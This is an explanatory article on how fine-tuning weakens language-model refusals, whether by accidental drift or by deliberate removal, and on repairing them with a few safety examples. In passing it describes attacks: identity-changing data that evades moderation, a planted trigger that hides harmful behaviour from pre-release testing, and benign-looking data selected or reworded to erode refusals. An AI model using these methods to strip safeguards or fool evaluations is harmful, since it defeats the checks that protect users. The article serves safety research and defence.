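# Restoring safety after fine-tuning: accidental loss versus deliberate removal

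## Accidental loss, deliberate removal and who controls the model

A large language model acquires most of its knowledge in pretraining, where it learns to predict text. Its developer then adds safety training, which teaches the model to refuse harmful requests, such as requests for working malware. Companies and researchers often adapt the finished model to their own task by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on a smaller dataset of examples of the task. Fine-tuning often weakens the model's tendency to refuse harmful requests, even when the dataset is harmless. Any later step that restores this tendency is called safety restoration, repair or realignment.

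Suppose a firm wants a chat model that turns employees' plain-English questions about its sales database into commands in SQL, the standard language for databases. The firm downloads a safety-trained model and fine-tunes it on a few thousand old questions paired with their correct commands. The model gets good at SQL. It also starts to answer some harmful requests that it would have refused before fine-tuning, and nobody at the firm has any reason to check for this.

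Zhang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Safety at One Shot*, ran a similar experiment. They fine-tuned an eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 model from Meta on a public SQL dataset. Its score on the SQL task, which measures how far its output overlaps with the correct answer, rose from 26.4 to 98.3. The share of harmful test requests it answered also rose, from 1.5% to 18.5%. A firm that checked only the SQL score would have called the project a success. The researchers then trained the model briefly on a single safety example, a harmful request paired with a refusal. The share of harmful requests it answered fell to zero, and the SQL score stayed at 98.3.

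That share is the attack success rate, or ASR, and lower is safer. The name is a little unfortunate, since in the firm's case nobody has attacked anything. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, write it as

$$\mathrm{ASR}(\theta) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{H}|} \sum_{x \in \mathcal{H}} \mathbf{1}\left[\mathrm{Judge}(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)) = \text{unsafe}\right]$$

Here $\theta$ is the model's weights, the numbers that make it up, and $\mathcal{H}$ is the set of harmful test requests. The model $\pi_\theta$ replies to each request $x$, and a judge (usually another language model) labels the reply safe or unsafe. The bracket equals 1 for an unsafe reply and 0 otherwise, so the formula is the number of unsafe replies divided by the number of requests. Zhang and colleagues used 330 requests, and the SQL training raised the number of unsafe replies from 5 (1.5%) to 61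 (18.5%).

The attack success rate (ASR) depends on which requests the testers pick and how strict the judge is. It also gives every unsafe reply the same weight, whether it helps someone write a rude message or commit a serious crime. ASR is therefore useful for comparing one model before and after a change, but much less useful for comparing results from different papers.

### Three kinds of fine-tuning data

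The distinction between losing refusals by accident and removing them on purpose goes back to *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (Qi, Zeng and colleagues, 2023), which tested both on the same two models. OpenAI let customers fine-tune the first, GPT-3.5 Turbo, without giving them the weights, while Meta had published the weights of the second, Llama-2-7B-Chat. The researchers wrote 330 harmful requests, thirty for each of eleven kinds of use that Meta's and OpenAI's policies prohibit. GPT-4 scored each reply from 1 to 5 for harm, and the paper's harmfulness rate, an ASR with a strict judge, counts only the replies that scored 5.

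They sorted fine-tuning data into three kinds. The openly harmful data paired harmful requests with answers that complied. The identity-changing data consisted of ten short conversations, with no toxic content, that gave the model a new persona that puts obedience to the user first. The harmless data came from Alpaca, Dolly and LLaVA-Instruct, public collections that developers commonly use to make models more helpful. Alpaca and Dolly pair ordinary instructions with good answers, and LLaVA-Instruct does the same for questions about images.

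| Fine-tuning data | GPT-3.5 Turbo, before and after | Llama-2-7B-Chat, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Openly harmful, 10 examples | 1.8% → 88.8% | 0.3% → 50.0% |
| Openly harmful, 100 examples | 1.8% → 91.8% | 0.3% → 80.0% |
| Identity-changing, 10 examples | 0% → 87.3% | 0% → 68.2% |
| Harmless (Alpaca) | 5.5% → 31.8% | 0.3% → 16.1% |
| Harmless (Dolly) | 4.5% → 23.9% | 0.6% → 12.1% |
| Harmless (LLaVA-Instruct) | not tested | 0% → 18.8% |

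The starting rates differ because each dataset had its own system prompt, the standing instructions that precede a user's message. Qi and colleagues kept each prompt the same before and after fine-tuning, so the prompts cannot explain the rise.

In 2023, fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten examples, for less than $0.20 in fees, undid most of the safety training that developers had done with thousands or millions of examples. Stanford HAI's *Safety Risks from Customizing Foundation Models via Fine-Tuning* (2024), a policy brief by the same researchers, points out that the fine-tuned model also helped with harmful tasks that appeared nowhere in its new training data. The researchers think fine-tuning removed the refusals that had hidden the model's existing harmful capabilities, rather than teaching it new ones.

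Screening what customers upload may not stop deliberate removal. Neither OpenAI's moderation tool nor the GPT-4 judge flagged any of the ten identity-changing conversations.

With harmless data the rise was smaller, but it affected people who had done nothing wrong and had no reason to look for it. Qi and colleagues imagine a company that fine-tunes a model into a tutor for high-school students, trusts the original safety training to carry over, and ends up with one that will produce harmful material for teenagers. This unintended loss is benign drift. In deliberate removal, someone changes the data or the weights to make the model stop refusing.

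One cannot tell accidental loss from deliberate removal by reading the dataset. Openly harmful data can get into a training set by mistake, and Qi and colleagues warned that someone who knows about drift could look for the harmless dataset that erodes refusals most and use it as an attack. Screening would not catch such a dataset, because it contains nothing harmful.

The percentages are best read as a record of two models from 2023. Llama 2 is now several generations old, and OpenAI's *Deprecations* page lists October 23, 2026 as the shutdown date for GPT-3.5 Turbo and its fine-tuned versions. The same page gives January 6, 2027 as the date from which even existing customers can no longer start new jobs on OpenAI's self-serve fine-tuning platform. Benign drift also occurs in newer open models, where Guo and colleagues measured ASRs of up to 85.7% after only 100 harmless examples.

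### Four questions about control

If we can't tell from the data what a person wants, it helps to ask what they can do. Four questions cover most of what we need to know about their abilities.

1. Who chooses the data? This person decides what the model learns, including anything hidden in the examples.
2. Who holds the weights? A holder can run the model, copy it and retrain it, with or without anyone's permission.
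3. Who runs the last training step? A repair lasts only until somebody trains the model again, so the order matters a good deal.
4. Who serves the model? Whoever runs it for its users can test it first, put filters around it, and take it down.

| Actor | Chooses the data | Holds the weights | Runs the last training step | Serves the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well-meaning customiser | The customiser | The customiser | The customiser | The customiser |
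| Defender given poisoned data or an untrusted model | An outsider, at least in part | The defender | The defender | The defender |
| Fine-tuning service | The customer | The provider | The provider | The provider |
| Hostile holder of the weights | The holder | The holder | The holder | The holder |

The first and last rows are the same because the firm with the SQL model and a criminal who has downloaded the same weights have identical powers. Either could apply any repair, but only the firm will, once it learns of the problem. A repair that needs fewer examples, costs less or preserves skill at the task wouldn't change that.

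The defender in the second row has received data or a model that may be unsafe. An outsider may have slipped harmful examples into a dataset that the defender then trained on, or the model may have come from a source the defender has no reason to trust. In *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* (2026), for example, the defender has both the original model and the damaged one but has never seen the attack data, so the defender knows exactly how the weights changed but can only guess why. This case is much closer to the firm's than to the criminal's because the defender wants the refusals back and can train the model.

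A fine-tuning service divides control of the model between the customer and the provider. In the usual arrangement, described by Zhang and colleagues, the customer uploads a dataset, the provider trains the model on its own servers, and the customer uses the result through an interface without receiving the weights. When Qi and colleagues used OpenAI's service, the only training setting they could change was the number of passes over the data. A customer who wants to remove the model's refusals can still do harm with this limited control. *Harmful Fine-tuning Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) surveys attacks in which a few harmful examples in the customer's data are enough to compromise the model. The provider can intervene before and after training. Microsoft, for example, rejects a training job if its automatic checks find harmful content above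 a set severity, and it tests the fine-tuned model for harmful responses before the customer can deploy it.

A provider that has failed to use a power over its model can start using it at any time, for every customer at once, whereas a developer that has published its weights cannot do this for copies already downloaded. The Stanford HAI brief concludes that breaking the refusals was as easy and cheap through OpenAI's service as with Llama's published weights, and it advises policymakers to focus less on the distinction between closed and open models. Its conclusion is a fair description of 2023, when OpenAI held three of the four powers in the table and its customers still got unsafe models.

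Qi and colleagues mixed safety examples into the uploaded data, as a provider could do without asking, and fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo again. Adding 100 safety examples to 100 openly harmful ones reduced the harmfulness rate from 91.8% to 23.0%. For Alpaca, 500 safety examples reduced it from 31.8% to 19.7%, and doubling the number to 1,000 gave no further improvement. In every case, the model remained less safe than it was before fine-tuning.

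### When a repair is a safeguard

It follows from the table that a measure protects against a person only if it works without that person's cooperation.

Whether a repair counts as a safeguard depends on who it is meant to stop. *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, similarly advises developers to name the threat actors they have in mind and the assumptions they are making when they set out what their safeguards must achieve. The few minutes of training that repaired the SQL model protect against the firm's employees and customers, who can type messages to the model but cannot retrain it. Some of them may find a prompt that gets past the refusals, but that was true of the original model as well. The repair does not protect against the firm itself, which could skip it or reverse it in an afternoon.

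A repair that fails the test against the firm can still be useful. Most organisations that fine-tune a model presumably don't want it to help with crimes, and they need a cheap, reliable repair. But it is a mistake to treat such a repair's success, such as an ASR returned to zero, as evidence that a published model will stay safe whoever downloads it. OpenAI acknowledges in its *gpt-oss model card* that once its open-weight models are released, determined attackers could fine-tune the refusals away, and OpenAI could neither add new protections nor revoke access.

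Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, draw nearly the same line. They limit their survey to safeguards that apply to open-weight models and that a user "cannot" trivially disable. This excludes output filters, which a company can enforce on its own servers but anyone with the weights can easily switch off. They add that enough fine-tuning will undo any safeguard inside a model. A safeguard can therefore at most make removal take a lot of effort for someone who has the weights.

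Whether a defence works sometimes depends on a single row of the table. *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* also covers a defence in which providers freeze part of the model so that a customer's data cannot alter it. When harmful examples were mixed in with ordinary task data, the freeze had a useful range against accidental contamination, but not against an attacker who could set the proportion of harmful examples. In both situations the provider ran the training and could freeze part of the model without anyone's consent; the difference was who chose the data.

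So a measure that doesn't need a person's cooperation can still be defeated by that person, which the "only if" in the test allows for. The clearest example comes from Qi and colleagues and involves testing every fine-tuned model on a set of harmful requests and refusing to release the ones that fail. A closed provider can impose this check on all its customers, while the developer of an open model can do little more than ask for it in the licence. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo to refuse harmful requests as usual unless they contained a trigger, a phrase that switches on hidden behaviour planted in training. On the ordinary test, the model's harmfulness rate was 4.2%, close to the original model's 1.8%. With the trigger added to the same requests, it was 63.3%.

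## How harmless fine-tuning weakens refusals without erasing them

The firm with the SQL model planted no trigger and uploaded nothing harmful, but its model still lost some of its refusals. To find out why, Guo and colleagues fine-tuned two open-weight chat models on harmless data, measured a large amount of damage, and examined the models' internals. They concluded that a fine-tuned model still computes a signal in favour of refusing, but a signal in favour of complying now outweighs it. This explanation is plausible, though some of the evidence for it is weaker than it looks from the headline figures.

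### A hundred harmless examples

Guo and colleagues trained Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 100 or 5,000 examples from Alpaca, using both full-parameter training and LoRA. Full-parameter training can change every weight in the model. LoRA needs fewer computing resources because it trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights fixed. They also made two more versions of each model by first giving it extra safety training, on either 256 or about 10,000 examples. They tested all the models on the 330 harmful requests written by Qi and colleagues, with GPT-4o mini as the judge.

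| ASR of each model version | Before | Full-parameter, 100 examples | Full-parameter, 5,000 | LoRA, 100 | LoRA, 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, as released | 6.2% | 75.4% | 71.2% | 2.4% | 44.8% |
| Llama, 256 safety examples | 0% | 85.7% | 74.8% | 24.5% | 58.8% |
| Llama, about 10,000 safety examples | 0% | 59.6% | 67.6% | 11.0% | 31.2% |
| Qwen, as released | 7.3% | 63.6% | 57.9% | 4.5% | 9.1% |
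| Qwen, 256 safety examples | 0% | 72.4% | 69.4% | 0.1% | 21.2% |
| Qwen, about 10,000 safety examples | 0% | 67.5% | 57.6% | 2.5% | 16.7% |

Full-parameter training on 100 examples took only 25 weight updates (five passes over the data in batches of 20), after which the released Llama model answered three quarters of the harmful requests. Training on 5,000 examples made it no worse. With LoRA, the same model answered 2.4% of harmful requests after 100 examples, slightly fewer than before training, and 44.8% after 5,000. Qwen followed the same pattern, except that LoRA did it much less harm. Replacing Alpaca with Dolly made little difference. After full-parameter training on 100 Dolly examples, the released Llama model answered 66.9% of harmful requests and the released Qwen model answered 73.6%.

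The four versions with extra safety training answered none of the harmful requests at first, but after fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples they answered between 59.6% and 85.7% of them. Llama with 256 extra safety examples ended up less safe than Llama with none. After LoRA training on 100 examples, both extra-trained Llama versions were less safe than the released model, even though it had started with a higher attack success rate (ASR). For anyone planning a repair, an ASR of zero is evidently a poor guide to how safe the model will be after further training.

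The method of safety training doesn't seem to be the problem either. Guo and colleagues also tried direct preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers instead of written refusals. The Llama version trained this way went from 0% to 67.0% after 100 examples.

A repair probably lasts only until the next round of fine-tuning, but the experiment didn't test this. The researchers gave the extra safety training to intact models, whereas a repair starts from a damaged one. They did repair some damaged models, with 10 or 50 safety examples, but never fine-tuned them again. Such models might turn out sturdier or more fragile than the ones in the table. Until somebody checks, the firm would do well to repair and retest its model after every round of fine-tuning.

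### What changes inside the model

Guo and colleagues began by asking which changes to the weights affect refusals most. Their tool was the Fisher matrix, which measures how sensitive a model's behaviour is to small changes in its weights. Let $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ be the probability that a model with weights $\theta$ gives response $y$ to prompt $x$. The gradient $g$ lists how fast the logarithm of that probability changes as each weight changes. The Fisher matrix is an average of products of these gradients:

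$$F(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x,y}\left[g\,g^{\top}\right], \qquad g = \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$$

If the prompts $x$ are harmful requests, $F$ describes how easily the model's responses to them shift. A small change $\Delta\theta$ to the weights shifts those responses by about $\tfrac{1}{2}\Delta\theta^{\top}F\,\Delta\theta$. Each eigenvalue $\lambda$ of $F$ belongs to one direction of weight change, and a step of length $\alpha$ in that direction shifts the responses by about $\tfrac{1}{2}\lambda\alpha^2$. A direction with a large eigenvalue has sharp curvature. If its eigenvalue is 100 times that of another direction, a step one tenth as long has the same effect.

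The researchers estimated this matrix separately for each block of weights, using 100 harmful requests with refusals as the responses. For comparison, they did the same with 100 science questions and their correct answers. In the starting model, refusals depended on a few directions much more than scientific knowledge did. The largest eigenvalue made up 49.1% of the sum of the top 64 for refusals, compared with 27.1% for science. In the second-to-last layer, the shares were 71.8% and 22.3%.

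Extra safety training then reduced the largest refusal eigenvalues about a hundredfold across most of the network. Harmless fine-tuning partly reversed this, but only near the output. In one matrix of the final layer, the curvature rose by a factor of 11.2 for refusals and 1.2 for science. Guo and colleagues infer that fine-tuning disrupts the last stage of processing, where the model's internal state turns into words, and leaves most of the earlier processing unchanged.

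The inference could have cause and effect reversed. The curvature estimate uses gradients of the probability of a refusal, which are close to zero when a model is nearly certain to refuse and grow as it becomes less certain. So curvature would probably fall with safety training and rise again with drift, whatever caused the drift. That doesn't explain why the rise appeared only in the last layers, which remains the best part of this evidence. Another problem is that curvature was low when fine-tuning began, which should have protected refusals against small updates. Either the 25 updates weren't small or curvature isn't the only factor.

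A training method that seeks flatter regions provided a partial test. It cut the damage done by 100 examples from 67.5% to 24.5% on the Qwen version with about 10,000 safety examples, but only from 75.4% to 63.3% on the released Llama model.

#### Reading the signals layer by layer

A language model passes its input through a stack of layers, 32 of them in this Llama model. Each layer updates an internal state, which is a long list of numbers. After the last layer, an output step converts the state into a score for every word or word fragment that could come next. Guo and colleagues applied this output step early, to the state after each layer, at the point where the reply is about to begin. They then compared the best-scoring opening for a refusal with the best-scoring opening for a compliant answer:

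$$m_\ell(x) = r_\ell(x) - c_\ell(x)$$

Here $r_\ell(x)$ is the highest score after layer $\ell$ among a list of refusal openings, and $c_\ell(x)$ is the highest among a list of compliant openings. The margin $m_\ell$ is positive when the top refusal opening scores higher than the top compliant one.

In the intact model, the refusal score exceeded the compliance score in the late layers. In the fine-tuned model, the refusal score still rose through the middle and late layers, but it never exceeded the compliance score, which rose earlier and higher. This is the most direct evidence that drift weakens refusals without erasing them.

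The researchers also intervened on the models, since a readout like this only provides observations. They copied the intact model's internal state after one layer into the same place in the fine-tuned model, then let the fine-tuned model continue from there. Copying the state after the final layer restored 96.9% of the refusal margin. Copying in the other direction, from the fine-tuned model into the intact one, made the margin negative.

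The 96.9% is high largely because the swap came after the final layer, where only the output step remains. Copying the intact model's state at that point is close to copying its answer, so a figure near 100% was almost guaranteed. Swaps at earlier layers restored less, which is more informative because it means the later layers of the fine-tuned model were still pushing towards compliance.

*Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* uses the final-layer swap as a ceiling for measuring other swaps. On the same Llama model, copying the state after layer 15 was enough to recover at least half of that ceiling. Unlike the other experiment, this one used harmful training data and LoRA, and it copied states throughout the reply instead of only at the start. The results don't contradict each other, but together they make it hard to claim that refusals always break at the very end of the network.

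Results for models that take spoken input are also mixed. *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026) found that the refusal signal rose sharply between layers 20 and 26 in two models. Harmless fine-tuning on either speech or text suppressed this late-layer signal in one model, but fine-tuning on text preserved it in the other.

#### What survives

*Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* trained a simple classifier to tell harmful from harmless prompts using the intact model's internal state, then applied it unchanged to the damaged model. On Llama, the classifier still ranked the prompts well, scoring between 0.892 and 0.997, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. But models that had never had safety training separated the prompts almost as well (0.907 to 0.944, against 0.946 to 0.976 for their safety-trained counterparts). The ability to recognise harmful requests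 therefore seems to come mostly from pretraining, so its presence in the damaged model is little evidence that anything from safety training survived.

Guo and colleagues also tested the fine-tuned Llama models without retraining them, by making them begin their replies with a fixed apology such as "I'm sorry". ASR fell from 85.7% to 34.9% in the version with 256 extra safety examples, and from 59.6% to 2.1% in the version with about 10,000. They argue that an apology contains no knowledge about safety, so whatever produced the refusals must already have been in the model.

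Some of the safety training probably survived the harmless fine-tuning. Both versions had the same fine-tuning and the same apology, but only the one with far more safety training went almost to zero. This evidence is partial, because any fluent model might tend to follow "I'm sorry" with a refusal simply from having learned English. Running the same test on a model with no safety training would help to settle the question.

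The apology is a limited repair. Whoever serves the model has to insert it, and a database assistant that began every answer with it wouldn't be much use, so the provider would still need a way to decide which requests should get it.

### The rival account: conflicting gradients

An older explanation holds that learning the task and keeping the refusals pull the weights in opposite directions. Training reduces a loss, a number that measures how far the model's outputs are from the desired ones, by moving the weights a small step against the loss's gradient. Let $g_{\text{task}}$ be the gradient for the new task and $g_{\text{safe}}$ the gradient for refusing harmful requests. After one step of size $\eta$ on the task, the safety loss is approximately

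$$L_{\text{safe}}(\theta - \eta\, g_{\text{task}}) \approx L_{\text{safe}}(\theta) - \eta\, \langle g_{\text{task}}, g_{\text{safe}} \rangle$$

If the two gradients point in broadly opposite directions, the product in angle brackets is negative and the safety loss goes up, so training that improves the model at the task also makes it worse at refusing.

*NeuronGuard* (2026) reports such conflicts in a large fraction of fine-tuning steps. In *Gradient Surgery for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning* (2025), the task and safety gradients conflicted persistently when a quarter of the training data was harmful. Removing the part of the task gradient that opposed safety kept the model's harmfulness low, which is good evidence that the conflict was weakening safety, at least when some of the training data was harmful.

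The account of how harmless data weakens refusals comes from He, Xia and Henderson (2024), whose *What is in Your Safe Data?* used gradients to rank Alpaca examples by how likely each was to erode refusals. They then fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 examples at a time. Random examples gave an attack success rate of 13.0%, compared with 66.5% for the 100 ranked most likely to erode refusals and 3.8% for the 100 ranked least likely. Lists and mathematics were common among the highest-ranked examples.

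Guo and colleagues conclude that conflict affects how bad the damage gets, but that ordinary drift can break refusals without it. They trained Llama 3.1 on 100 low-conflict examples selected by each of two ranking methods from earlier work. Attack success rates were 52.7% to 54.6% with the first method and 61.8% to 70.6% with the second, compared with 63.4% to 83.0% for random examples.

This conclusion may be premature, because it isn't clear that the low-conflict examples were low in conflict. Guo and colleagues describe their first method as comparing each example only with harmful training data. In an earlier ranking of that kind by He and colleagues, the hundred examples ranked safest gave an attack success rate of 53.1%, higher than the 46.6% for the hundred ranked most dangerous. The rate fell to 3.8% only when the ranking also took refusals into account. The second method, from *Benign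 Samples Matter! Fine-tuning On Outlier Benign Samples Severely Breaks Safety* (Guan, Hu and colleagues, 2025), ranks examples by how unusual they are, not by how much they conflict with safety.

The test did not refute the rival account, but it may have measured the wrong quantity. The better ranking still needs to be tested on Llama 3.1. It might well do worse there, since a hundred randomly chosen examples did far more damage to Llama 3.1 than to Llama 2 with the same number of passes, batch size and learning rate, although the two studies used different test requests and judges.

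#### Conflict that develops during training

The two accounts may be closer than they look, because He and colleagues measured gradients at the start of training, and a conflict could appear later. Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026) work out how this could happen in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*. They assume that refusals depend on a few sharply curved directions, that the first task updates almost entirely miss them, and that the curvature of the task loss then bends the path of training towards them. Under these assumptions, a check of the gradients on the first step would find nothing wrong, but the distance travelled in the sensitive directions would grow at least with the square of training time $t$. Damage grows with the square of that distance, so early in training it grows at least in proportion to $t^4$. At that rate, doubling the training time multiplies the damage by sixteen.

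Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring*, observed something similar when they trained Qwen3-8B on 5,000 harmless Dolly examples. They tracked how far the weights moved in a "danger" direction, which they had found by training a copy of the model on harmful data. Most of the movement came early, while the model's safety score fell only from about 5 to 4. The movement then slowed, but the score fell below 1. The weights hardly moved along the direction that safety training had taken, so the drift was not safety training in reverse.

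Both the curvature account and this theory hold that refusals depend heavily on a few directions. Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, looked for a separate safety region in five Llama and Qwen models and didn't find one. The directions that strengthened safe behaviour also strengthened useful behaviour. This is compatible with concentrated curvature, since the few directions that matter most to refusals can also affect other behaviour. But it means that protecting those directions during fine-tuning would probably also limit what useful behaviour the model could learn.

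#### Learning to answer instead of refuse

Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Offset Learning*, examine conflict in behaviour instead of gradients, asking whether training replaces a refusal with an answer, even when the request is harmless. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct initially refused only 3% of ordinary Alpaca questions, so training on them replaced few refusals. LoRA training on this data raised its average harmfulness from 1.01 to 1.13 on a scale from 1 to 5. They then reworded harmless questions so that the model was more inclined to refuse them, and kept the original harmless answers. Training on these examples raised the model's attack success rate from 1% to 94%, although an automatic content filter flagged none of them.

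That 94% is the share of replies without a stock refusal phrase. The average harmfulness score was 2.82, so many of the replies can't have been fully harmful. Still, the contrast with ordinary data is large, and it fits the LoRA results from Guo and colleagues, where 100 ordinary examples caused no measurable harm to the released models. It also suggests how benign drift could arise by accident. A hospital or a computer security company may have many legitimate questions that sound alarming, and training a model to answer them could weaken its refusals elsewhere.

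The researchers tested their explanation by pairing the same reworded questions with refusals, and expected this to leave the model safe. The model was safe, but only because it now refused most or all harmless questions too, so they consider the test unresolved.

In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Meta's small Llama-3.2-1B model on questions from Alpaca and Dolly, once with the datasets' own answers and once with answers the model had produced itself. Training on the model's answers did far less damage. The training procedure evidently causes little drift by itself, and the damage depends on how far the new answers differ from what the model would have written anyway.

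### How far to trust the percentages

Guo and colleagues studied two mid-sized models, and their full-parameter training was harsher than much ordinary customisation. On MMLU, a four-option multiple-choice test of general knowledge, the released Llama model dropped from 68.6% to 55.0% after training on 100 examples. After 5,000 it scored 28.0%, barely better than guessing, and few firms would deploy a model that damaged. Qwen is more worrying because it lost less than five points on MMLU after 100 examples, yet its ASR still reached 63.6%. With LoRA, neither model lost more than half a point on MMLU after 100 examples.

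Gentler training towards a real goal can leave safety nearly unchanged. Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, used LoRA to teach models four tasks with checkable answers, such as school mathematics, and chose the settings that gave the best accuracy. Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful replies 5.1% of the time before training and between 3.6% and 7.8% of the time afterwards, depending on the task. After training on mathematics, it looked safer than the original on one set of harmful requests and less safe on another.

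Their results also include a false alarm. A small Qwen model trained on multiple-choice science questions appeared to give harmful replies 48.7% of the time, up from 27.0%. It had learned to answer everything as if it were a multiple-choice question, so many of its replies were single letters, and the automatic judge labelled many of these meaningless replies unsafe.

Chance also affects how much fine-tuning weakens refusals. Fraser and colleagues tested 150 checkpoints, which are saved copies of a model from different points in training. They repeated each training run five times, changing only the random seed, the number that fixes chance elements such as the order of the data. In the most extreme case, Llama-3.2-1B after four passes over the Dolly dataset, the model fulfilled 73% of 440 unsafe requests with one seed and 82% with another. That is a difference of about 40 requests between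 two models that a paper would describe identically.

Raising the temperature, a setting that controls how much randomness goes into choosing each word, from 0 to 0.7 made the fine-tuned Llama models more harmful on average but had no clear effect on the models from Mistral AI. At 0.7, repeated tests of an unchanged model gave different scores, and the scores generally varied more after fine-tuning. When asked to insult a group of foreign students, the same model rebuked the user in one test and complied in another.

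None of this undermines the main result from Guo and colleagues, because chance can't plausibly explain the difference between 6.2% and 75.4%. But smaller gaps in their table, such as 59.6% against 67.6%, may be noise, since each figure averages only two seeds. The firm with the SQL model has the same problem on a smaller scale. To find out whether its model has drifted, it should run the test several times at the temperature its employees will use, and have somebody read a sample of the replies.

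## Restoring refusals with a few safety examples

Once the firm learns that its SQL model has drifted, the obvious repair is to train it a little more, this time on refusals. Zhang and colleagues, who ran the SQL experiment, found that one safety example can be enough for this repair, and that the extra training takes only a minute or two. They presented the result at ICLR 2026, a major machine-learning conference. The result is encouraging for a defender who trains the model last, but it is weak evidence about what happens if somebody trains the model again.

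### Choosing one refusal

The researchers collected 256 harmful requests in eleven categories and had Llama-2-7B-Chat write a refusal for each. They wanted a repaired model that would treat harmful requests as the original model did and still do the new task as well as the fine-tuned model. They wrote this as an optimisation problem with two levels. The upper level chooses which examples to train on:

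$$\min_{\mathbf{w}}\; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D}_{\text{harm}}} D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_{\theta_0}(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\theta(\mathbf{w})}(\cdot \mid x)\big) + \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D}_{\text{task}}} D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_{\theta^*}(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\theta(\mathbf{w})}(\cdot \mid x)\big) + \lambda \|\mathbf{w}\|_2^2$$

The lower level trains the fine-tuned model on the chosen examples:

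$$\theta(\mathbf{w}) = \arg\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x_i, y_i)}\left[-w_i \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x_i)\right], \quad \text{starting from } \theta^*$$

Here $\theta_0$ is the original safety-trained model, $\theta^*$ is the fine-tuned one, and $\mathbf{w}$ has a 1 for each chosen example and a 0 for the others. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, $D_{\text{KL}}$, measures how much two models' reply probabilities differ, and is zero when they agree. The term with $\theta_0$ keeps the repaired model close to the original on harmful prompts, and the term with $\theta^*$ keeps it close to the fine-tuned model on task prompts. The $\lambda$ term penalises large selections, but it has no effect once the researchers fix the number of examples. When they set that number to one, the problem is to find the best of 256 candidates.

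The repair training itself doesn't protect the SQL skill, although the formula may give that impression. It is ordinary fine-tuning on a refusal, with no task data, and the model keeps the skill because the training starts from the fine-tuned model and stops early. Zhang and colleagues made ten passes (epochs) over a single example, or ten weight updates.

The selected example paired a question about how to get past a system's security checks with a two-sentence refusal. The researchers used it to repair several models, so the firm could copy it and skip the selection step.

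Other refusals worked less well. After training on 100 openly harmful examples, a Llama-2-7B-Chat model answered 95.2% of harmful requests. The researchers repaired it with a single refusal, testing each one separately. Three refusals of very general requests, including the best-performing one, reduced the attack success rate (ASR) to between 0% and 0.3%. A refusal to write malware reduced it to 16.4%, and a refusal to give tailored financial advice reduced it to 15.2%.

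Even an example that barely refuses can work. When the researchers searched a public dataset from Anthropic instead, the best candidate was an exchange in which the user asked to be told something bad and the assistant replied that it didn't understand the question. Ten passes over this exchange still brought Llama 2 and Llama 3.1 down from about 95% to zero. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the repair depends on the refusal's meaning rather than its wording. But this reply has little to do with safety, so the repair may partly work by making the models less forthcoming in general.

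### What the repair brought back

The researchers tested the repair on three open-weight models of seven or eight billion parameters. They weakened each model's safety by fine-tuning it on harmless SQL data and, separately, on 100 openly harmful examples.

| ASR | Before fine-tuning | After SQL data | After SQL data and repair | After harmful data | After harmful data and repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
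| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.5% | 18.5% | 0% | 95.5% | 0% |
| Mistral 7B | 23.6% | 34.5% | 17.0% | 98.5% | 16.4% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 12.1% | 27.0% | 9.7% | 98.8% | 10.0% |

The repair barely changed SQL performance. Llama scored 98.3 before and after, Mistral went from 85.6 to 85.4, and Qwen from 99.2 to 99.1. Greater damage also didn't make the repair harder. After training on 1,000 openly harmful examples, Llama answered 99.4% of harmful requests, and the same single refusal brought that rate back to zero.

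Mistral's result is the most informative because the model answered almost a quarter of the harmful requests even before fine-tuning, and the repair returned it to only somewhat below that level. If one refusal taught a model to refuse from scratch, Mistral should have ended up about as safe as Llama. It seems more likely that the repair reactivates whatever tendency to refuse the developer had already trained in, which would also explain why it needs so few examples. The repair therefore won't make up for weak refusal training in the model a firm starts with.

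Zhang and colleagues also repaired GPT-4.1 through OpenAI's fine-tuning service. SQL training had raised its ASR from 0% to 12.4%. The repair returned it to zero, while the SQL score fell from 100 to 99.8. They used ten examples, the minimum the service allowed. This reasonably counts as a success for repair with very little data, but it didn't test repair with one example.

A score of zero on the 330 test requests also doesn't prove that a model would refuse all similar requests. A model that answers 0.9% of them would still score zero about one time in twenty.

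#### Results from other teams

Guo and colleagues ran a similar experiment on the models they had damaged with harmless Alpaca data. For models trained on 100 harmless examples, just 10 safety examples brought ASR back to 0% in both the Llama and Qwen families. For models trained on 5,000 harmless examples, 50 safety examples were enough. Judging by the recovery training settings they list, the 10-example repair also took about ten weight updates.

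Their repair restored refusals but not lost ability. One of the Llama versions had fallen from 66.5% to 30.6% on the MMLU knowledge test during full-parameter training on 5,000 examples, and after the repair it scored 32.7%. The repair also lowered some scores. On BoolQ, a test of yes-or-no questions about a short passage, the versions with the most safety training dropped from 66.5% to 55.8% (Llama) and from 78.6% to 65.5% (Qwen). Guo and colleagues mention these large drops as an exception. In the models that had lost their refusals through LoRA training, the repair lowered no score by more than about a point.

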